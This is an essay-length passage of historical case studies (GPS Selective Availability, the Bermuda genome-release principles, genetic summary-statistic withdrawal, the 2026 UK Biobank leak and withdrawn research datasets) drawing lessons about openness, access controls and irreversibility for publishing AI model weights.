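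Jamming and spoofing work just as well on a degraded signal, so bringing back Selective Availability, which limited civilian accuracy until 2000, would not prevent them. Other features of an open system do make these attacks easier. The civilian signals have a published format and no encryption, so they are easier to imitate than the military ones. In 2004 the United States and Europe also agreed to make their civilian signals compatible, which put them in the same frequency bands, apart from the military signals. Receivers can use both systems together, but an attacker can also jam both at once without disturbing military users.

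Weeden argues that the Pentagon had less reason to protect civilian signals against interference because it wanted to be able to deny them to an enemy. The ability to block signals regionally, which made it safe to remove the error, may therefore have left civilian users more exposed to attack.

### How long the government could have reversed it

Money described turning off the error as "essentially a software fix", and the military could have turned it back on in much the same way. In this respect GPS is more like hosted access to an AI model than published weights, because no user has a copy that would keep working if the operator changed or stopped the signal. But the GPS operator has less control than a model's host, because it can't study logs or cut off one customer. It can only deny the signal to everyone in an area, including people who use it harmlessly.

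The government never used its power to bring the error back. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, when other agencies were taking maps off their websites, it publicly confirmed that civilian GPS would stay accurate. It did so again during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to *Selective Availability*, an official history.

Selective Availability caused problems even when it was switched off. Aviation equipment had to be able to handle an error that the satellites no longer broadcast, and manufacturers had no live signal to test it on. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a government advisory board also believed keeping the feature made other countries distrust GPS just as alternatives were emerging. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. The first of them went into orbit in 2018. Ten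 were in orbit by 2026, alongside 11 from the previous generation, according to MeriTalk's *Space Force Launches Final GPS III Satellite*, and some older satellites were still working. The hardware for Selective Availability has been disappearing gradually as old satellites retire.

Foreign competition made the power to degrade the civilian signal much less useful before the hardware for doing so was gone. Some American officials had hoped that a free and accurate GPS would discourage other countries from building their own systems and keep the world dependent on one the US military controlled. Europe went ahead with Galileo anyway. According to Weeden, the Bush administration had accepted by 2004 that it could not control satellite navigation worldwide. The Pentagon's occasional proposals to charge for GPS failed partly because a fee would have given other countries another reason to build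 alternatives. Russia already had its own system, Galileo began its first services in 2016, and many phones now use American, Russian, European and Chinese signals together. If the United States degraded its civilian signal today, those phones could rely on the other systems, much as Landsat users could have switched to Sentinel-2.

Withdrawing GPS would still do great damage, because so much equipment depends on it. O'Connor and colleagues estimated that an outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, assuming the foreign systems failed too. Legitimate users would suffer most of the harm, as they did in 2026 when the US government forced Anthropic to take two hosted models offline.

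## The Bermuda Principles: daily release of human genome sequence

The Human Genome Project was an international public effort to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. It ran from 1990 to 2003, with laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and, from 1999, China. The project released its results as files that anyone could copy and keep. Biologists normally shared data when they published a paper, and from 1992 American funders gave genome researchers six months to release theirs. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed to release data much sooner, ideally within a day.

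### What the scientists agreed

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, organised the meeting, and about 50 scientists and officials came. John Sulston, who directed the Trust's Sanger Centre near Cambridge, wrote the draft principles on a whiteboard. Laboratories would post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases on their own websites, preferably every day, even though it might still contain errors. They would send a sequence to the public databases as soon as they had checked and annotated it.

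The text of the agreement was looser than the rule people often cite, which is release within 24 hours and no patents. In the summary reproduced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, sequence was to be released "as soon as possible", with automatic daily release expected only "in some centres". The summary doesn't mention patents. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, pieced together the understanding about patents from transcripts, letters and interviews. Francis Collins, who ran the genome programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), noted the group's view that a sequence of unknown function was "not an appropriate subject for patent protection". One of his colleagues wrote afterwards that the laboratories would not try to patent the sequence they produced.

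Early release was a defence against such patents. An invention has to be new, so once a sequence was public, nobody could patent it merely for having sequenced it. In 1991 the NIH had applied for patents on fragments of hundreds of brain genes that one of its scientists, Craig Venter, had identified without knowing what most of them did. The NIH later gave up the applications, but companies were filing similar ones. Researchers feared that anyone studying many genes at once would need permission from many owners.

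Some companies shared this fear. The drug maker Merck paid for a project that put gene fragments into a public database within 48 hours, and by August 1995 the project had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck wanted to sell drugs, so it benefited if the sequences used to find them were free. The scientists in Bermuda did not oppose all patents, and they expected companies to patent tests and treatments based on the public sequence.

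### From worms to humans

The idea of daily release came from biologists who studied *C. elegans*, a worm. Their laboratories divided up the work and shared unpublished results, at first through a newsletter and later over computer networks. Sulston and Robert Waterston, of Washington University in St. Louis, led the sequencing of the worm's genome. Until 1993 they released only finished sequence because the rest was too unreliable. Then better software reduced the errors, and in late 1994 they began to post unfinished sequence as well. A month before the Bermuda meeting, the St. Louis laboratory was posting its data every night, but the Sanger Centre only once a week.

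Sulston and Waterston wanted early release for practical reasons. In 1996 about 99% of the human genome remained to be sequenced, and several laboratories could easily have worked on the same famous disease gene while nobody sequenced the less interesting regions. Each laboratory therefore announced which regions it would sequence. Under rules from the second Bermuda meeting, in 1997, it could reserve a region for at most a year. It could also reserve only about three times as much as it had released the year before, so a laboratory that withheld its data would lose its claim to future work.

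Release also let the laboratories check one another. They agreed on a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases for most finished sequence, and planned to exchange raw data so that others could reassemble it and look for mistakes. Embarrassment also helped keep laboratories on pace, since everyone could see who was behind. Elbert Branscomb, who led the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation".

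Some scientists doubted that quality required daily release. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who had mapped the yeast genome, favoured open data but boycotted the meeting. He said a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly. Venter and his colleague Mark Adams argued in *Science* that smaller laboratories should not have to release unreviewed results. Sulston replied that people could ignore the unfinished data if they wished. But the mouse genome project had been releasing its data monthly, which left time for checking, and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was never the only way to coordinate the work. Daily release was often only a target, and in 1997 some centres were still releasing data as rarely as once a quarter.

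### How the funders enforced it

Most people at the Bermuda meeting had no authority to bind their governments. The agreement worked because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which paid for 90% of the human sequencing, both made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. The NIH could not simply forbid patents, because a 1980 law, the Bayh-Dole Act, lets universities patent inventions they make with public money. Rather than seek an exemption, the NIH discouraged patents on raw sequence and said it would watch for them. Its grantees appear to have complied.

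The agreement was harder to reconcile with policy abroad. American law let inventors apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, but European law did not. A European laboratory that released a gene's sequence immediately could therefore lose the chance to get a patent, even if it later worked out what the gene did.

Germany had promised eight companies early access to data. Laboratories could keep their data confidential for up to six months, after which the companies had three months to look at them before anyone else. In March 1997 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy warned the German research ministry that a programme with such restrictions was not really part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to turn down a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted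 the sequencing laboratories, although it kept the policy for other genome research until 2004. The ministry later said that it could not trace any patents to the companies' early access.

In Japan, finished sequence could take up to six months to reach the public. The NIH, the Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust sent a similar warning in 1998, and the Japanese funding agency then let its main sequencing programme release data under an unwritten understanding. The French national centre released its own human sequence daily but could not promise the same for joint projects with other laboratories. China joined the project on condition that it followed the rule. Most of these governments made an exception for one prestigious project without changing their general patent policies.

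### The contest with Celera

In May 1998 Venter announced that a new company, later called Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome within three years and for much less money than the public project. It planned to sell subscriptions to its database and to patent some genes. It also promised to release data every quarter, but never did. Celera broke the whole genome into random fragments and used software to reassemble them. The public project had rejected this method for fear that it would leave gaps.

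Celera downloaded the public sequence each day and combined it with its own data, which the public project could not use in the same way. Open release without conditions always allows this one-way use, and a company can likewise build a closed product on another developer's open weights. The funders responded by keeping the public data unrestricted and speeding up the project. The Wellcome Trust increased its spending, and the project concentrated its work in five large centres and moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003.

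Some critics wanted Congress to stop paying for work that a company, Celera, would do anyway. Collins told a House committee in June 1998 that Celera's plans might change if its shareholders no longer wanted to give data away. He also pointed to the public project's daily data release, which became a much more prominent argument for the project than it had been. Waterston doubted that the Bermuda agreement would have had the same impact without Celera.

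Celera and the public project published draft genomes in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing while the public project continued, so for up to two years some genes were available only from Celera. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) reports that non-commercial users could take up to a million bases at a time for free, or more under an agreement with the company. Users could not pass the data on, and anyone with a commercial use had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies knew that the same genes would be free by 2003, but they paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access because, Venter said, "They didn't want to wait for it."

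### What the restrictions cost

These two years made it possible to compare genes that were briefly restricted with genes that were public from the start. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010, revised 2013), Williams traced 27,882 human genes and identified 1,682 that Celera had sequenced first. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers on its links to diseases and other traits and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it.

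| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Difference | Difference after allowing for earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | −0.88 | −0.33 |
| Some evidence of a link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | −16.2 points | −15.8 points |
| Strong evidence of a link | 4.6% | 7.3% | −2.7 points | −1.7 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% | −2.4 points | −1.4 points |

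The simple differences are misleading because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early. The genes left to Celera were less promising on average, and scientists had written fewer papers about them before 2001. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000. The adjustment removed more than half of the difference in papers and some of the difference in tests. The remaining differences were 15% of the average number of papers per gene and 23% of the average rate of testing. Across all her methods, Williams estimates the reduction in research and products at roughly 20% to 30%.

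Earlier papers may not capture everything that made a gene promising, so she also compared each gene with itself:

papers on a gene in a year = (the gene's usual level) + (the level for all genes that year) + β × (1 while only Celera had the gene, otherwise 0)

This method removes the effect of lasting differences between genes, as the Landsat study's method did for blocks of land. Williams estimated β at −0.11, so a gene had 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera restricted it. That is 45% of the average, which is low because most genes have no papers in a typical year. However, scientists may write more about any new gene as they get to know it, which would also increase the number of papers after the restrictions ended.

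Her third comparison avoids this problem by using only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the earlier literature does not predict which came first. Researchers published more papers on each group in the year it became public. After that, papers on the two groups appeared at similar rates, but the genes made public in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait through 2009. The gap is statistically significant in only some years, but it is consistent with one extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of about one year's research.

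The reason the restrictions mattered is less clear, since academics could use the data for free. Williams suggests that they were unsure what the terms allowed. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. A company that wanted a licence had to describe its idea to Celera, which might develop the same product itself. The study counted a gene as public once it entered the NIH's standard reference database, where more researchers would have come across it. Some of the effect may therefore come from genes being easier to find, which would help explain why the number of papers increased in the same year.

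The results also don't show how much research was lost overall, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead. Williams calculates that if Celera's genes had led to papers and tests at the same rate as the other genes sequenced in 2001, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests. The adjusted differences in the table give about 550 papers and 24 tests. But competition from Celera probably brought the whole genome into the public domain sooner, and Williams does not try to work out whether the company did more good than harm.

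This study supports free release over Celera's terms. It is some of the best evidence that openness itself adds value, because the genes in both groups had already been sequenced. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite it as evidence that daily release was better for innovation than Celera's approach, but it compares free access with restrictions that lasted a year or two, so it can't show that releasing data daily was better than releasing it monthly.

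### Why gene patents had less effect

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that on average gene patents had no important effect on later research or products. This may be surprising, because patents last much longer than Celera's two years of restrictions, which did slow research.

Patented genes attract more research than other genes, but they did so even before anyone patented them. Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, which had received similar attention beforehand. The two groups went on to have similar numbers of papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests. Sampat and Williams also used differences in how lenient patent examiners are. Applicants are assigned an examiner largely by chance, so genes that went to a lenient one were more likely to be patented for reasons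 unrelated to their value. This method gave less precise estimates but supported the same conclusion.

Sampat and Williams think disclosure may explain why their results differ from those for Celera. Patent applicants had to reveal the exact sequence, and anyone could read it whether or not the application succeeded. Researchers could start work and deal with the licence later, whereas Celera's customers had to accept its terms before using the data. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two studies, neither of which tested it directly. It suggests that a licence on openly published weights might hold back later research less than an agreement people must sign before getting access.

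An average can also hide serious problems with particular genes. Myriad Genetics held patents on genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent a natural DNA sequence merely by isolating it. Britain and the European Union still allow such patents, according to *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research* (2024). Sampat and Williams warn that companies that can't get patents may keep their data secret or restrict it by contract. Celera used contracts to restrict its data when its patent applications failed.

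### Credit for the people who release data

Laboratories that released their data daily could spend years producing a sequence and then see somebody else publish the first analysis of it. In 2000 the NIH's genome institute let the producers reserve the right to publish the first full assembly and broad analyses, while anyone could publish work on particular genes.

In 2003 the Wellcome Trust held another meeting, in Fort Lauderdale, partly because of Celera's use of the public data. The participants extended early release to other projects whose main purpose was to create a shared resource. Instead of daily release, they asked producers to release data quickly and before publication. They also asked users to give producers proper credit, and funders to pay for the databases and the work of sharing. A meeting in Toronto in 2009 extended early release to more kinds of genetic and protein data.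 Neither agreement had much formal enforcement, so both depended on researchers' respect for their colleagues.

Compliance has been uneven. *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell, 2021) reported that scientists were struggling to keep data free, even though journals and funders had adopted the project's principles. By then, repositories held genetic data on tens of millions of people. Cook-Deegan and colleagues attribute the uneven compliance partly to the growth of commercial genomics and to differing national laws, including those that protect study participants' privacy.

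### Misuse and permanence

Most documented complaints about use of the public sequence concern competition and credit. Celera profited from data it had not paid for, and some researchers published analyses before the data's producers could, but the project had deliberately put the data in the public domain. The Wellcome Trust worried early on that outsiders would patent the sequence. Many people, including scientists in the project's own laboratories, did patent discoveries based on it, but the project's leaders had wanted the sequence to lead to useful discoveries.

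Maxson Jones and colleagues describe no case in which anyone used the reference sequence to hurt people, but this is weak evidence on its own because they were writing a history of data sharing, not of security. The sequence itself gives better reasons to expect little harm. The laboratories assembled it from the DNA of several anonymous donors, so it is not the genome of any one person. An insurer or employer could not use it to discriminate against someone without also having that person's own genetic data. The sequence also revealed little about what most genes did, and nobody could build a human from it, whereas laboratories can build some viruses from their sequences.

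The project could not have withdrawn the sequence, because databases in the United States, Europe and Japan copied new entries from one another every day and users had their own copies. Permanence was part of the appeal for the project's leaders. Because the sequence had been published, even deleting every copy would not have made it new again under patent law.

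## Genetic study results: opened, withdrawn and partly reopened

Publishing the reference genome exposed nobody's medical history, but to find the genes that contribute to a disease, researchers need DNA and health records from thousands of patients and volunteers. Cook-Deegan and colleagues describe how the tradition of daily, unrestricted release that began in Bermuda had to adapt once data came from individual people. Geneticists compromised by restricting access to each person's record but publishing averages for whole groups. In 2008 a new statistical test showed that these averages could reveal who had taken part in a study.

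### What was public before 2008

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of sites. At each site, people commonly carry one of two versions. If one version is more common among the patients, a gene nearby may affect the disease.

In 2006 the NIH set up a database of these studies, dbGaP, with two levels of access. Researchers had to apply for the records of individual participants. Anyone could download the summary results, which included how common each version was among patients and among healthy people, according to NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008). Journals also required researchers to share these results so that others could check the quality of the data.

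Most participants had signed consent forms after researchers promised to keep their information private. Scientists already knew that a record of a few dozen genetic sites could single out one person. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* dates that finding to 2004 and gives the number as 30 to 80. But for years, researchers widely considered averages over thousands of people safe to publish.

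### How an average can reveal a participant

In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) described a forensic test for whether a particular person's DNA is present in a mixture from many people, such as the traces on a surface that many people have touched. The test also works on the published averages of a genetic study, because they are much like measurements of such a mixture.

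The test needs the person's own DNA profile, the study's averages, and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. Everyone has two copies of each site. Call the two versions A and B, and let Y be the share of the person's copies that are A, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Let M be the share of A in the study and P its share in the reference population. For each site, the test calculates:

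D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

D is positive if the person is closer to the study than to the general population. A participant pulls the study's average slightly towards their own value at every site, so their D tends to be slightly above zero. For anyone else, D should average out to about zero. The test then combines all the sites, where s is their number:

T = (average of D) ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √s)

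Suppose A makes up 30% of copies in the general population, and 999 of a study's 1,000 participants together match that figure exactly. The table shows how the remaining participant changes the study's average.

| Person's value (Y) | Share of people with this value | Study average (M) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.3007 | 0.7000 − 0.6993 = 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.3002 | 0.2000 − 0.1998 = 0.0002 |
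| 0 | 49% | 0.2997 | 0.3000 − 0.2997 = 0.0003 |

D is positive in every row and averages about 0.0003. In a real study, the other participants would not match the population exactly, and these chance differences would typically move the study's average at a site by about 0.01. That is over 30 times as much as one participant moves it, so a single site can't show whether someone took part. But chance raises D at some sites and lowers it at others, while taking part tends to raise it at every site. Averaging D over 50,000 independent sites divides the chance error by √50,000, or about 224, to less than 0.00005. The participant's average of 0.0003 is more than six times that error, and fewer than one outsider in a billion would score that high.

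Real sites are not fully independent, and reference averages contain errors. Homer and colleagues therefore ran simulations with genetic data from 1,423 people. They found that 10,000 to 50,000 sites were enough to detect someone who contributed between 10% and 0.1% of a mixture. They also mixed real DNA, in some cases from more than 200 people. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified all the contributors and no one else. In two-person mixtures it also flagged the contributors' close relatives, so a parent's DNA profile can be enough to detect a son or daughter.

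Studies published separate averages for patients and for healthy people, so a match with the patient group would reveal a diagnosis. But an attacker would first need a detailed DNA profile of the target or a close relative, and few people had such a profile in 2008.

### Withdrawal and reopening

The NIH removed the summary files from its public sites on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared. It planned to move them to the controlled part of its database, where researchers would have to apply for access. The Wellcome Trust and the Broad Institute, a genetics centre in Massachusetts, also withdrew their files, according to The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access*. David Craig, the paper's senior author, had helped the NIH assess the risk early on, although he said it "really sounds kind of farfetched". Elizabeth Nabel, who helped lead the NIH's oversight of these data, thought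 it unlikely that anyone had violated a patient's privacy. Open Access News (2008) quotes her as saying the NIH "wanted to err on the side of caution".

Some scientists thought the harm from the closure would outweigh the risk it removed. Brad Malin, who studied genetic privacy at Vanderbilt University, said in American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* that the closure would hinder ordinary researchers looking for correlations. Others feared that waiting for approval would delay or prevent some studies. Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009) debated the decision a year later in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, and reactions still covered the full range of opinion.

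The NIH could not withdraw the files that researchers had already downloaded freely from its databases, and anyone who had kept a file could still run the test on it. Scientific papers also contained some of the same information. Later work found an even higher risk from the small sets of statistics that papers routinely print, according to *Differentially private genome data dissemination through top-down specialization*. The closure therefore gave the most protection to participants in later studies, whose averages nobody had yet downloaded. It also meant that honest researchers lost easy access to both old and new studies.

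The NIH became less cautious over time. Kaiser's *NIH Unperturbed by New Way of Peering into Personal Genomic Data* (2012) reported that the agency took no new steps after researchers found another way to link a person's DNA to anonymous data in a public database. In November 2018, after two rounds of public consultation, the NIH announced that it would reopen the summary results of most studies. Its *Access to Genomic Summary Results* explained that open access had large potential benefits for research and care and little risk to privacy. The NIH made exceptions for studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised conditions. The institution that submits a study decides whether its results are sensitive. Open access began in May 2019, according to NHGRI's *Directors Report* (2019), after the files had been closed for more than ten years.

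There appears to be no documented case of anyone using these averages to expose a participant, although an attacker could run the test privately and the victim might never find out. Scientists predicted that closing the files would delay or prevent studies, but nobody seems to have counted how many were affected. The NIH therefore closed and reopened the files largely on judgement.

When the NIH first published the averages, it had no test like Homer and colleagues' to check them with. The files were the same in September 2008 as in July, but people had learned how to get more information from them. A developer that publishes model weights takes a similar risk, since its safety tests can cover only the kinds of misuse known at the time. Later research may also show that a danger was exaggerated, as the NIH came to believe about the averages.

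### Controlled access in practice

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds genetic and health data on 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. It has given researchers controlled access to the data since 2012. A research institution must have a record of genuine health research and be in a country not under British, American or European Union sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The applicants describe their project, and an access committee decides whether it is health research in the public interest. The institution then signs a contract, usually for three years, that forbids it from selling the data or passing it on.

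These details come from an oversight committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June. Researchers must also submit annual reports, publish their findings and delete the data when the project ends. UK Biobank compares their papers with the projects it approved, and can audit an institution or ban it.

Until 2024, however, most approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. By then UK Biobank had supplied copies to more than 4,000 projects, and it relied on the researchers to keep them safe and eventually delete them. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download data, and in June 2026 about 700 had not confirmed deleting their copies. Journals often ask scientists to publish their analysis code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded participants' data along with their code to public sites such as GitHub.

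In 2021 UK Biobank opened an online platform where researchers could analyse the data without downloading them. In 2024 it made the platform compulsory for almost everyone and blocked downloads of the original files. Researchers could still download their results, because they needed them for publications, but UK Biobank did not check whether the files downloaded as results contained participants' records.

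### The 2026 sale listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed it. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or sold summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One of these advertised data on all 500,000 participants. The records could include a participant's sex, month and year of birth, lifestyle and measurements from biological samples, but did not include names or addresses, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*.

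UK Biobank traced the three listings to projects at Chinese hospitals. Two hospitals told it that a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other, neither registered on the project, had used a registered colleague's account to export data. The source of the third listing was still unclear in June. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered the records so that the data could be exported from the platform as results. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank banned the hospitals it held responsible. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but it had to rely heavily on the institutions' own accounts and could verify little of them.

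The access committee had approved the projects but had never checked the reported culprits. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that researchers need oversight while they use the data, as well as vetting before they get access.

UK Biobank could end access to its data, which the publisher of an open file cannot do. On 23 April, at the government's request, it shut the platform to everyone and stopped analyses that were still running. Banning only the hospitals would not have been enough, because any user could have exploited the same flaw. More than 28,000 researchers received an email about the closure, and some complained that they would miss deadlines for theses or funded projects.

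UK Biobank at first expected to reopen in early May. In *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), later announced a phased return from September and extended all projects by six months, but researchers were still waiting in mid-September. By 22 October the platform had passed an independent security check and was waiting for official approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). A notice for a December meeting, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes the dataset as reopening in stages. The closure therefore lasted at least six months.

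Better controls will also slow ordinary research. Under Collins's plan, researchers could not download even their results at first, and UK Biobank would then check a limited number of results by hand. Checking them all by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank is buying an automated system, which it hopes will be working in 2027. Institutions will also have to confirm that they have deleted the data from finished projects before they can regain access.

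### Could anyone identify the volunteers?

UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without that person's help. Most volunteers seem to have accepted its reassurances. By 22 May, 276 of the roughly 425,000 people it could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 of them had confirmed.

The campaign group medConfidential (2026) claims that the data have "all leaked" and that a buyer could get detailed records for about the price of a pint of beer. That goes further than the confirmed evidence, which concerns tables of records. Researchers have never been able to download the volunteers' whole genome sequences, for example, although before 2024 they could download less complete genetic data. But UK Biobank can't disprove the claim, because it doesn't know what happened to every copy.

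According to UK Biobank's report, the risk from genetic data is relatively small, because an attacker would need a matching sequence from another source that included the person's name. Homer and colleagues' test has much the same requirement, which becomes easier to meet as more people have their DNA tested. The oversight committee found little hard evidence on how easily someone could identify a participant, and recommended new research that takes current and future AI models into account.

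It was also concerned about AI models trained on participants' records, because it saw a "reasonable prospect" that a user could prompt such a model to reproduce the records. A researcher who published the model's weights might therefore also publish the records, even if no file of them ever left the platform.

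## Research datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

When the NIH took its summary files offline in 2008, it could not find out what happened to the copies researchers already had. Withdrawn computer science datasets are easier to track because researchers normally name the data they use in their papers. Anyone can check whether new papers use a withdrawn dataset, although this misses people who use it without publishing.

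### AOL's search logs

In the summer of 2006 the internet company AOL posted about 20 million search queries on its research website for academics to use. They came from 657,426 accounts and covered March to May of that year, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but it used the same number for all of that user's searches. People often search for their own town, relatives or illnesses, so a long list of searches can reveal who typed them. The New York Times used such clues and phone listings to identify user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia.

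The file attracted little attention for about a week, until bloggers found it that weekend. AOL removed it by the night of Sunday, 6 August, but people had already posted copies elsewhere, according to MediaPost's *AOL Search Data Released* (2006). One blogger, whose post circulated on the Interesting People mailing list, estimated that about 1,000 people had the file. The blogger also published its checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, so that people could check whether their copy was genuine.

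The Times published its article about Arnold on 9 August, three days after AOL removed the file. Sutherland (2006) reported in *EFF Goes After AOL* that individuals and businesses were using the data the following week. Copies are still online.

Academics were more careful. The Times reported later that August that researchers longed to use the logs but were hesitating. They probably hesitated more because of the privacy scandal than because the file had been removed, since anyone who wanted a copy could find one.

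### Counting uses of withdrawn face datasets

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), measured what happened after two better-known withdrawals. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, which researchers used to develop software that follows a person from one camera to the next. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of "celebrities", many of them fairly ordinary citizens. Critics pointed out that the people in both datasets had not consented and companies tied to mass surveillance were using the data. The creators took both datasets down in April 2019.

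Peng and his colleagues searched an index of scientific papers for any that cited these datasets or their derivatives. Derivatives included cropped, cleaned or relabelled versions of a dataset, and face recognition models trained on its images. The researchers sampled 20% of the papers for each withdrawn dataset and added 400 papers on a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which remained available. Peng then read all 946 papers and recorded which data each had actually used.

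| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derived datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Models already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Scaling up from this 20% sample gives roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020. The true numbers were probably higher, because the search missed some derivatives. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers found at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its removal. They called the removal "only a cosmetic response".

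That judgement may be too harsh. Some of the 2020 papers were probably under way or under review before April 2019. More importantly, neither count shows how many papers would have used the data if the creators had left them online, so withdrawal could have halved the number of uses and still left hundreds.

Removal may have worked on the files the creators controlled. The sample contains 13 uses of the original Duke footage in earlier years but only one in 2020, and Peng and his colleagues could not find the original anywhere online. These numbers are small, and most researchers already preferred DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version that other people had made and that was still available. It accounted for 63 of the 73 uses in 2020. MS-Celeb-1M was harder to contain, because copies of the original remained on two public archives and 20 software repositories still offered models trained on it.

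### Why researchers kept using the data

Researchers test new methods on the same images as earlier papers so that they can compare the results. One student asked on Reddit whether anyone had a copy of DukeMTMC, explaining that every paper on their thesis topic used it. Two of the five such requests that Peng and his colleagues found mentioned the privacy investigations or linked to reports of them, so at least some of the people asking knew why the dataset had been withdrawn.

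Other users may not have known about the withdrawals. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules, but the dataset's website showed only an error message. Neither team asked people to stop using the data.

Taking down the websites also removed the official copies of the licences. The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing on the dataset or its derivatives. Of 21 repositories that had offered models trained on the dataset, only three mentioned the non-commercial limit. The creators of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, did better by asking everyone to stop using it and delete their copies.

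Even a clear notice doesn't guarantee that people will stop using withdrawn work. Journals formally retract unsound papers, but scientists often cite them anyway. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers whose retractions were at least two years old. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. Scientists could have checked the citation index OpenAlex, which correctly marked nearly all the papers as retracted. Most of the papers had few late citations (the median was one), and some of those may have been critical.

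Some researchers also had good reasons to use withdrawn data. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) examined how having your photograph in a training set affects whether software can identify you. The researchers knew that Microsoft had withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, but used a derived version from Imperial College London because they wanted results that would apply to commercial systems. If every copy had disappeared, the privacy problem that prompted the criticism would have been harder to study.

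### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the public web, with captions. The non-profit LAION compiled it for training AI models, and Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators with open weights, was trained on some of the linked images. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. The paper identified 1,008 suspected links that still worked.

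LAION took the dataset down on 19 December and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version. It had removed 2,236 links, which it found by comparing the dataset with records from child protection organisations, without opening the links or viewing the images (LAION, 2024). It also required people to state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading, which made the new version somewhat less open.

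LAION also wanted to help people clean their old copies, but a list of the illegal links would have shown readers where to find the images. It therefore removed those links along with tens of millions of other entries. Anyone with an old copy can delete every entry that is missing from the new version without learning which ones were illegal.

The dataset's format also helped, because LAION-5B contains links and no images. Once an image is removed from its website, nobody can reach it through any copy of the list. LAION estimated that about 1,200 of the 2,236 links were already dead. Dead links don't affect images that people had already downloaded for training, however. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. There appears to be no public count of how many users deleted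 or cleaned their copies, but in August 2024 LAION was still urging laboratories to switch to the new version.

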